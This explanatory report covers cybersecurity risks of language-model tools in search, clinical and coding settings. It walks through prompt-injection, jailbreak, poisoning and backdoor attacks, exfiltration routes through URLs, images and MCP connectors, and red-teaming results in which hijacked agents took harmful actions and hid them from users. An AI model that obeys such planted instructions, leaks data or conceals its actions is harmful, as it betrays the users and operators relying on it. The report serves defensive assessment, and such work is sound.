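# Cybersecurity Risks of Scaling Large Language Models in Web Search, Healthcare and Software Development Tools

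## How the tools work and how they are attacked

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions. The model itself only produces text, so companies build products by adding ordinary software that fetches input for the model and acts on its output. Three of the most common products are assistants that answer questions from the web, assistants that draft clinical notes, and agents that write and run software.

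All three kinds of tool read a lot of *untrusted content*, meaning text, images or files that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered. The operator is the organisation that sets the tool up, such as a hospital. The same tools often hold private data or can change things. Most of the risks covered here come from this combination, because a stranger's text can steer the model that holds the data.

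### One stream of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. When someone asks a search assistant a question, the software combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the question, and the text of any pages it has fetched into one long sequence. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The model also takes actions by generating text. To open a file, for example, it writes the file's name in an agreed format, and the surrounding software opens the file.

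Nothing in this procedure marks which parts of the sequence are instructions and which are data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the model's first step, which turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A conventional model has one embedding per token, so the word "delete" enters the model as the same numbers whether the operator wrote it or a stranger put it on a web page. The model has to infer from context whether to act on it. Developers help by placing special markers around each part and training the model to give the operator priority. This makes the model more likely to follow the operator, but it can still fail. In earlier experiments that *ASIDE* summarises, no model reliably separated instructions from data.

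Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. When a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor typed into a database command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL, the command language, and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command.

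Language models do not separate instructions from data, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Inside the model, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it, and the tool may comply. He thinks it quite possible that this flaw will never be fully fixed, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. If he is right, the important limits belong in the ordinary software around the model, and a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should probably not use a language model.

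His pessimism concerns current designs, and Zverev and colleagues tried changing the design. Their method leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so that from the first layer on the model can distinguish instructions from data. They tested this on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, inserting an unrelated request into either half. A model scores well if it carries out the request when it is in the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of standard models trained on the same examples. On one benchmark, with one planted instruction per prompt, the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, averaged over the models.

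The change helps, but more than a quarter of those attacks still worked. The models were also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For the method to work, the software must identify in advance which text is data. This is easy in an email program but harder for a coding agent asked to follow the set-up steps in a project's documentation, because the user wants the model to follow instructions it finds in a file.

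### Three typical tools

A search assistant turns a question into search queries, retrieves pages and composes an answer with links. It reads the question, the earlier conversation and pages that anyone may have written. The simplest assistants can only answer. Those that operate a browser are *agents*, meaning language models that take actions through tools. They open pages, click and fill in forms, sometimes in accounts the user is already logged in to. An attacker who can publish a page might want the assistant to recommend a product, link to a fraudulent site or reveal the conversation. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which malicious text on web pages extracted users' past conversations with an agent.

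A clinical assistant typically works inside the electronic health record. It reads the consultation transcript, earlier notes, test results, and letters from other clinics, then drafts a note for the doctor to check. Some can do more, such as the discharge assistant Goh and colleagues describe, which drafts patient instructions and prepares medication changes but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral. An attacker may want to steal patient records or alter them, and a summary that omits an allergy could hurt someone even if no data leaves the hospital. Untrusted content arrives as part of normal work, in imported notes and outside documents that nobody would suspect.

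The coding agent has the widest powers of the three. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs the tests, reads the output and tries again. It may also read bug reports from the public, documentation on the web and code packages written by strangers. It often runs with the programmer's permissions, which let it do most of what the programmer can do on that machine, including reading passwords and access keys. These credentials are a natural target for attackers. The software being built is also a target, because a flaw planted in it reaches everyone who later installs it.

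The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these attacks agent hijacking. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* defines the term as placing malicious instructions in any data that an agent may take in, such as emails, websites or code repositories, typically to make the agent send out the user's sensitive data or run malicious code.

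### The main kinds of attack

*Prompt injection* is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In the direct form, the attacker types this input into the model. For example, a visitor might persuade a library chatbot meant to answer questions about opening hours to write limericks instead. That is harmless, but the same weakness in a chatbot with access to patient files could let an attacker obtain a list of everyone with a given diagnosis.

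In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read while working, such as a web page, a referral letter or a code file, without touching the tool itself. For example, a cook could put a line in white type on a recipe page asking AI assistants to end every answer with the word "rhubarb". A user who asked for a summary of the recipe would then see "rhubarb" at the end without knowing why. Goh and colleagues credit Greshake and co-workers with systematically demonstrating such attacks through web content and emails, and note that images can also carry the instructions. The victim is usually the user, who has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack.

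A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to give a user help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor that refuses to give out quiz answers might reveal them when a pupil asks for a short story in which a teacher reads them aloud. Goh and colleagues treat jailbreaks and prompt injection as related but distinct, whereas Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection, or its goal. The useful difference for an assessor is that a jailbreaker is a user seeking help the developer has forbidden, while in an indirect injection an outsider uses the model to attack its user.

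Other attacks begin before anyone uses the tool. *Data poisoning* means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If someone fills enough web pages with the claim that a town's clock tower is bright blue, a model trained on those pages may repeat it. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A summarising model might work normally for years but switch to rhyming couplets whenever a document contains the phrase "purple teapot". Ordinary testing will miss this unless a tester happens to try the phrase, and Goh and colleagues warn that a tampered model can keep its normal scores on standard benchmarks.

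Attackers can extract private data from a model's training data or from whatever the tool can read at the moment, such as open files, a patient's record or the system prompt. Moving private data out of a system to an attacker is called *exfiltration*. Leaks of training data depend on *memorisation*, a model's ability to reproduce passages it was trained on. If a firm trains a model on its internal email, an outsider who types the first half of a message may receive the second half. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang insist that an evaluation must name the source of a leak, because different sources need different remedies. For example, training a model to memorise less does not stop a search function from returning documents the user should never have seen.

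An attacker can also waste the operator's computing power. Every token takes time and costs money, so a visitor can raise the operator's costs by asking a public chatbot to write out every whole number up to a billion. Goh and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which repeated requests for an excessively detailed report on the same scan slow the system for other staff.

Real attacks combine these types. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an instruction planted in a poisoned document and disguised with unusual characters, which makes the model reveal its system prompt and then calls a tool that has more permissions than it needs. An assessor should therefore not expect each incident to match a single entry in the published lists of such attacks, such as the one from the security foundation OWASP, which puts prompt injection first.

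### Model scale and deployment breadth

"Scaling" a language model can mean two things, which affect security differently. *Model scale* is the size of a model, measured by its parameters, its training data and the computing power used to train it. *Deployment breadth* is the number of users, data sources, tools and permissions that an operator connects to a model. A developer can increase scale alone by releasing a far larger model in the same plain chat window, and a hospital can increase breadth alone by giving last year's model write access to the medication list.

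To judge the effect of scale, an assessor has to ask whether a larger model is harder to attack when everything around it stays the same. A more capable model may be better at working out which text comes from the operator, but it may also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions once it has accepted them. Only measurement can settle the question. Much of the evidence comes from *red-teaming*, which is testing a system by attacking it with permission, and from *system cards*, the reports developers publish alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks.

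Every source or tool added to a system enlarges its *attack surface*, which is all the points at which an attacker can put something in or get something out. It can also increase the damage an attacker can do once inside. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, even if the model is unchanged. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no more power than the strangers do. Permission checks like this are *safeguards*, the protections that an operator or developer adds around a model, which also include filters and approval steps.

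### How widely people use these tools

The best usage figures are for programmers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026 and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells coding agents, but it set regional quotas and reweighted the answers to account for factors including respondents' familiarity with its products.

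Developers adopted AI tools quickly. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers in the site's annual survey used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Respondents chose to take part, and the site promotes the survey mainly to its own visitors. The question also changed in 2026, so the newest figure is not exactly comparable with earlier ones, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

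The available figure for search is older and comes from Google itself. Search Engine Journal reported from the company's earnings call that AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool, had over 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and was available in 40 languages. By July 2026, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, was describing AI Mode and AI Overviews, the summaries shown with Google's search results, as a single experience. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of the technologists surveyed still look for answers by searching online, and 70% ask an AI.

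Use is hardest to measure in healthcare. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 36% of those working in healthcare used AI agents daily, compared with 44% in software development. The healthcare group must have been small, and a poll on a programmers' site will mostly reach the people who build hospital systems, so the figure is a poor guide to use on hospital wards. Goh and colleagues, writing in October 2026, list note-taking, emergency triage and training simulations as applications, but still describe risks to address before large-scale deployment.

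Deployment breadth includes the permissions tools have as well as the number of users, and the permissions probably matter more for security. Survey respondents show some restraint in granting them. The share of people using agents at work rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in the April poll, yet 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely unattended. In its larger 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

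## Listing what an attacker can reach

Two hospitals can buy the same assistant but face very different risks if only one lets it send email. An assessor therefore starts by drawing the particular installation, with the model in the middle, surrounded by the sources it reads, the private data stores it can open and the tools it acts through. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, uses the term "reachable surface" for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.

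### Drawing the system

The drawing should mark where untrusted content enters, where private data is held and where actions leave the system. Researchers often call the entry points sources and the actions sinks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) counts a tool call as a source if its output reaches the model and could contain an attacker's text, and as a sink if it can have side effects such as running code, changing a file or sending data out. The table marks these points for an invented assistant that helps a clinic process referrals.

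| Part of the system | Strangers' text can enter | Holds private data | Actions can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Yes, from any sender | Yes | No |
| Calendar | Yes, in invitations | Yes | Yes, as bookings and invitations |
| Drug-reference website | Yes, from anyone who can edit the site | No | Yes, in the addresses of requested pages |
| Patient record | Yes, in notes imported from elsewhere | Yes | Yes, as edits |
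| Outgoing email | No | No | Yes |

Some parts have more marks than one might expect. The patient record is in the clinic's own database, but it contains notes from other clinics, so text written by outsiders can reach the assistant through it. The website can receive data as well as supply it, because the assistant requests a page by sending the page's address, and the model can put any text in that address.

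The list is more useful if it also notes who could write to each entry point. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven kinds of attacker, from a member of the public who can only type prompts to an insider who can read logs and change settings. The clinic's main concern is what they call an external-content adversary, who controls only material that the tool will later read.

The assessor then follows each route from an entry to an action and looks for something that would stop an attack. According to OpenAI's guide, this should be an independent boundary, which holds even when an attacker has manipulated the model. A mail server that blocks emails to addresses outside the hospital meets this requirement, but a line in the system prompt forbidding such emails does not, because the model may not follow it.

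OpenAI calls the harm that remains possible despite these controls the "effective blast radius". The "maximum completed effect" is the most serious action the agent can finish before someone or something else has to decide whether to allow it. If a nurse must approve every outgoing email, the most the assistant can complete by email is a draft. But by then it has already read the patient's record, and it could still leak a diagnosis by putting it into a web address.

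### The three-condition test

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, gives a quick test for such a drawing. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to take, no way to give the agent orders, or no way to receive the data. If a firm's assistant already reads customers' letters and private files, letting it send email gives an attacker a way to steal those files.

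Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, tested the whole route with ten combinations of popular tools. For each combination, they planted instructions in outside content such as a web page, gave an agent in the code editor Cursor a routine task that involved reading that content, and checked whether they received private data. Nine combinations leaked data at least once in ten trials, and data leaked in 36 of the 100 trials overall. The combination that never leaked data joined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, which a model would rarely have reason to use together. The agent ran without asking for approval, and the models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

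Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition from sending data out to also include changing things. It allows an agent to meet at most two of the three conditions in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's details must ask before it books anything. A research browser that can send requests anywhere must work without the user's logins, and a coding agent with access to live systems may read only material from trusted authors.

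The wider condition suits clinics, where an attacker may want to alter records rather than steal them. But an assistant can satisfy the rule and still be dangerous. The rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. A referral summary that omits an allergy would fall into this category.

Willison thinks the route for sending data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. Willison notes that ordinary software appears to enforce these limits, so injected text cannot make the model lift them, although it can still distort an answer.

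Relying on human approval is riskier. In a study that Anthropic released in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software rather than the user reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

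The three-condition test matters only if some injections succeed, and Anthropic has also challenged that assumption. It commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack coding agents using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. The result is impressive, but even if the attempts were independent, it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking helper program that itself steals the data.

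### Connectors, memory and plugins

A connector links an assistant to another service, such as a mailbox or a database. The usual standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026).

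To offer a service through MCP, a developer writes a program called a server, which provides tools such as "search mail". The assistant's software puts a description of each tool, written in ordinary language, into the model's token sequence. The model picks a tool and writes a request. The server carries out the request and returns a result, which is also added to the sequence. A malicious server can therefore place instructions in its tool descriptions and results. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that users may think they are "connecting my agent to Slack" when they are really "running untrusted code with my credentials".

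Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and confirmed that 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two servers met all three of Willison's conditions. The dangerous combination usually appears when a user installs several servers, each of which might pass a review by itself.

A drawing of these connections also goes out of date. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected every entry in the public MCP registry in August 2026, covering 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so by changing the description or destination under the same identifiers. Many of these changes may be harmless rewording. But 370 servers had moved their network address to a different host under the same registered name, and MCP does not alert users who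 have already installed the server. The registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so it cannot be used to detect a change in what a tool does.

The version of MCP released in July 2026 tightens authorisation, according to the Model Context Protocol project's blog. It also moves important security duties from the protocol to developers and operators, SecurityWeek reports in *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, so an assessor cannot assume that a connector is safe just because it follows the standard. OpenAI's guide recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run. It also advises operators to block any new action in an updated connector until its owner has reviewed it.

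Long-term memory lets an injection take effect long after an agent reads it. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) compares two distances between an agent's reading of an injection and a later sensitive action. Sequence distance is the number of steps between them in the log. Influence distance is the number of steps on the shortest route when recorded links, such as the link between saving a note and reopening it, also count as steps. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned document at step 5, saves a note about it at step 6, reopens the note at step 24 and sends an email at step 25. The sequence distance is 20, but the influence distance is 3 (5 to 6, 6 to 24, 24 to 25).

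Across 454 pairs of injections and actions in simulated office tasks, the median sequence distance was 23 and the median influence distance was 12. Saved notes provided most of the shortcuts, along with contacts and calendar entries. Shortcuts were much rarer in a set of banking tasks that had no saved notes and took far fewer steps. The gap between the two distances did not predict which attacks succeeded, so a short influence distance shows only that an old injection could still affect a later action. A memory store needs to be marked on the drawing as both an entry and an action, even if only the agent writes to it.

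Plugins add both outside code and outside text, and Willison's list of products with data-theft flaws includes ChatGPT's plugins as early as May 2023. When several agents work together, each is another source of input for the others. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes five typical attack paths, including one in which a compromised agent passes malicious instructions to its peers.

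### Routes that are easy to miss

A map of what an attacker can reach can easily omit text that no person would notice. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported an attack on Notion's agent that hid instructions in white text on the white background of a PDF. When a user asked for a summary, the agent put a private client list into a web address and passed it to its search tool, which sent the list to the attacker's server. Few people would have marked the search tool as a way to send data out. The map should also include text inside images, which people can overlook too, and calendar entries, since outsiders can often send invitations.

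Attackers can also reach public web forms. In ForcedLeak, which Willison also describes, researchers placed instructions in a Salesforce form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked the company's agent about the enquiry, the agent sent out customers' details in the address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the researchers had bought one whose registration had expired.

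An approved destination can be unsafe even when its rightful owner controls it. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. The security firm PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that an injection could make the agent upload files to an attacker's account on that domain. Even a user's own inbox can be unsafe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and because emails can load images from outside servers, a user who opened a malicious one could give an attacker links to private files.

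Log files need two marks, one for private data and one for text sent by strangers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs among the possible sources of a leak. A log may also record the contents of a stranger's failed web request, and a coding agent will read that text when a programmer asks it to find out why the request failed.

### Counting paths and estimating exposure

An agent with m sources and n tools that can act has up to m × n paths from a stranger's text to an action. The clinic's assistant has four of each, so it has up to 16 paths. Long-term memory counts as both a source and an action, so adding it makes five of each and raises the limit by nine, to 25. These are upper limits because controls block some paths and a model is unlikely to follow others, as the music tool showed. Each path still needs checking, and OpenAI's guide recommends testing tools in combination as well as individually.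 Scoring then determines how much attention each path deserves.

Wider deployment also brings more attempts. If a tool reads D documents a day, a fraction f of them carry an injection, and each injection succeeds with probability s, the expected number of compromises per day is D × f × s. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 documents a day and 0.1% of them carry an injection, which gives 10 attempts a day. The operator can expect 0.05 compromises a day, or one every 20 days, at a success rate of 0.5%, and 0.85 a day at 8.5%. Both success rates come from published tests, but the other figures are invented.

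Wider deployment can cancel out the benefit of a safer model. The lower rate is one-seventeenth of the higher one, but if the operator connects the safer model to 17 times as many documents, the expected number of compromises returns to 0.85 a day. Even without that growth, ten attempts a day at 0.5% give about a 78% chance of at least one compromise in 30 days, if the attempts are independent. At a rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic's test cannot rule out, the operator could still expect one compromise about every 25 days.

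Real attackers' attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that one injection in 200 works every time and the rest never do, and an attacker who finds the one that works will keep sending it. The estimate is best used to compare designs, such as the clinic's system with and without outside calendar invitations.

### Many products on one model

Many products run on the same few models, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them. Suppose 100 products each have a 1% chance of being compromised by a new attack. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the attack compromises about one product. If they all share one model and its weakness, the attack usually compromises none, but one time in a hundred it compromises them all. The average is the same, but a hundred simultaneous failures are far harder to deal with, especially for a hospital whose backup tool uses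 the same model as its main one.

Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this when they tried one attack on seven models in five products, using three wordings and five attempts per wording. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted in every product. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in at least two of the five attempts for each product and wording. For some models, the product made a difference. GPT-4.1 leaked data in nine of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex but in none of a combined 30 in VS Code Cline and Cherry Studio.

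The drawing should therefore record which model and version each product uses. Using different models reduces the danger but does not remove it, because some attacks transfer between models.

### What stronger models give attackers

Attackers can also use language models to look for ordinary software flaws in anything on the drawing. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse in response. It also reports that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra is also more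 useful to anyone who gets past its protections.

Criminals were already using weaker models in this way. In May 2026, Google's threat researchers reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit let an attacker bypass two-factor login in a popular open-source system administration tool. The group planned to use it on a mass scale, but its own mistakes probably interfered, and the vendor has since patched the flaw.

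The pace has picked up since then. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. In November, Zorz's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reported a case close to the clinic's situation, in which attackers' AI agents exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts to break in.

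Defenders can use the same models, and experts disagree more about how fast things will change than about the direction. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how AI would shift the balance between attackers and defenders. On average they expected it to favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. The survey was completed by 34 people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so the exact figures mean little.

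An assessor has to plan for the next few years, when the attackers' advantage may be greatest. The drawing should include the ordinary software around the model, which may also have flaws. In Kraishan's scan of 14,353 MCP servers, roughly 7.6% had at least one serious weakness after a correction for false alarms. The most common was accepting network connections without a login. The controls on the drawing are software too. If only a mail filter separates a referral letter from an outgoing email, one unknown flaw in that filter opens the path between them.

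## Does a larger model resist hijacking better?

There is only weak evidence that a clinic would get a safer assistant by paying for the largest model its vendor sells. Newer models resist hijacking much better than those of 2025, but most of the improvement probably comes from how developers train them. In one of the few experiments that changed little except size, the larger models were mostly easier to hijack.

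### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The broadest comparison comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition that the security firm Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and British and US government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

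The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or a shop, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario stopped an ordinary conversation partway through, and the participant filled a gap in something the agent was reading. In one, a user asks for any urgent emails, and the participant writes the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The participant's goal is to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

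In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the concealment. The second condition reflects how people use agents, since a user who sees a normal answer has no reason to look further. Because of this condition, the headline success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and hid it well enough in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it 1% to 3% of the time.

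With both conditions applied, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two rates used earlier to estimate daily compromises. The organisers excluded four scenarios from a pilot round, leaving 37. The rates are shares of all attempts, and the roughly three-quarters that participants did not submit for judging count as failures.

Although only 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants found at least one that worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios. They found one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas when the competition closed.

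Attack success also varied with the kind of work. Across all models, the rate was 4.82% against agents using tools, 3.13% against agents operating a computer and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real sessions, may more closely resemble the material developers use in safety training. A model's average rate can understate the risk in the setting a buyer cares about. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer, almost double its 8.9% with tools.

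Unlike a stranger on the web, the attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact action to aim for. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models. But an attacker had only one gap to fill and one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. This limit holds only for attackers about as good as the participants, and OpenAI has since built a much better attacker.

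Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. The website hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, which should ease suspicion that the competition favored Anthropic's models.

### Capability and transfer

Capability was only weakly correlated with resistance to hijacking in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). Differences in science scores therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Thirteen models are too few to rule out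 a real effect, but any such effect would have to be weak.

The best evidence that larger models resist hijacking better comes from the Claude family. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three models, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Only Haiku wrote out its reasoning before answering, but such reasoning usually helps against injections, so it probably does not explain why Haiku did worst. The differences in capability may not come from size alone, however, because Anthropic may also have trained the three models differently. Amazon's models point the other way, since Nova 2 Lite, a newer model whose name suggests a lighter tier, was harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier.

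Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 models in the competition and two others, leaving out computer-use attacks for models that cannot process images. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, which has 235 billion parameters, so its size did not protect it. Of the attacks tried on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, 16% worked, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a large improvement in one generation, but the test does not show what caused it.

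Attacks that beat strong models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. An attacker who defeats the strongest model can therefore reuse the attack on many others. One group of 63 almost identical attacks, which presented the agent's task as a simulation with a false control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

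### Models that differ mainly in size

Commercial developers rarely publish parameter counts, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of size use open models that come in several sizes. In *Readable Before Actionable* (October 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen-2.5 on 480 artificial prompts, made by combining 40 injected instructions with six ways of framing them and two kinds of harmless data.

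| Qwen-2.5 model (parameters) | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 75% | 32.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 37.1% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 47.0% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 42.5% |

The smallest model was the hardest to hijack, but it also failed a quarter of the ordinary tasks. A model that cannot reliably follow its user will often fail to follow an attacker too. This does not explain why hijacking succeeded more often at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, because both models completed every ordinary task. The drop of 4.5 percentage points at 14 billion may mean little, because a gap of that size could well be chance with 480 prompts, and Yu and colleagues had compressed the largest model to fit it on one graphics card.

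The same test on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model close in size to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, gave an attack success rate of 27.1%, almost 20 percentage points lower. Model family made more difference than a nearly thirtyfold change in size. All of these models are small by current standards, so the table cannot show what happens at the size of a leading commercial model.

Yu and colleagues also searched the 7-billion-parameter model's internal state for a possible reason. A simple classifier using that state usually distinguished commands that were instructions from commands that were merely part of the data, even when quotation marks gave no clue. It scored 0.924, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The researchers then copied the part of the internal state that carries this distinction from one prompt's run into another's. Copying it in layers 8 to 16 of the model's 28 never changed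 which tool the model chose, but copying it in layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases.

A fairly small model can represent the difference between instructions and data before that difference has much effect on its behavior. If this is typical, models do not need extra size to detect the difference, and the weak point is how they use it when choosing an action. Training could plausibly change that. However, the experiment shows only that editing a model's internal state can change its choice, which does not prove that an unedited model chooses in the same way.

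Earlier work on simpler tasks also gave mixed results. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters to sort text, for example into spam and ordinary email. An attack program then added tokens to each text to make the model answer wrongly. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. When the task was to say whether one word was longer than another, size made no difference.

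Size mattered more once Howe and colleagues trained the models on examples of the attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same resistance, but their training took more computing power overall because each example required more processing. Attackers still had the advantage, since attacks succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computing power. Their advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that attacking very large models might eventually take more computing power than defending them.

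Sorting emails is very different from running a clinic's calendar, so the exact trends may not hold for agents. But the result suggests that size might help indirectly, by letting a model learn more from defensive training. This would fit the order of the three Claude models, though it would not explain why a 235-billion-parameter model did so badly.

In jailbreak research, the benefit of size depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in *Risk Under Pressure*. One method uses the model's own parameters to search for a string of tokens that defeats its refusals. Within ten steps, it succeeded on 99% of prompts with the smallest model and 73% with the largest. Another method, which needs much less compute, puts the request into ready-made templates. Its success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

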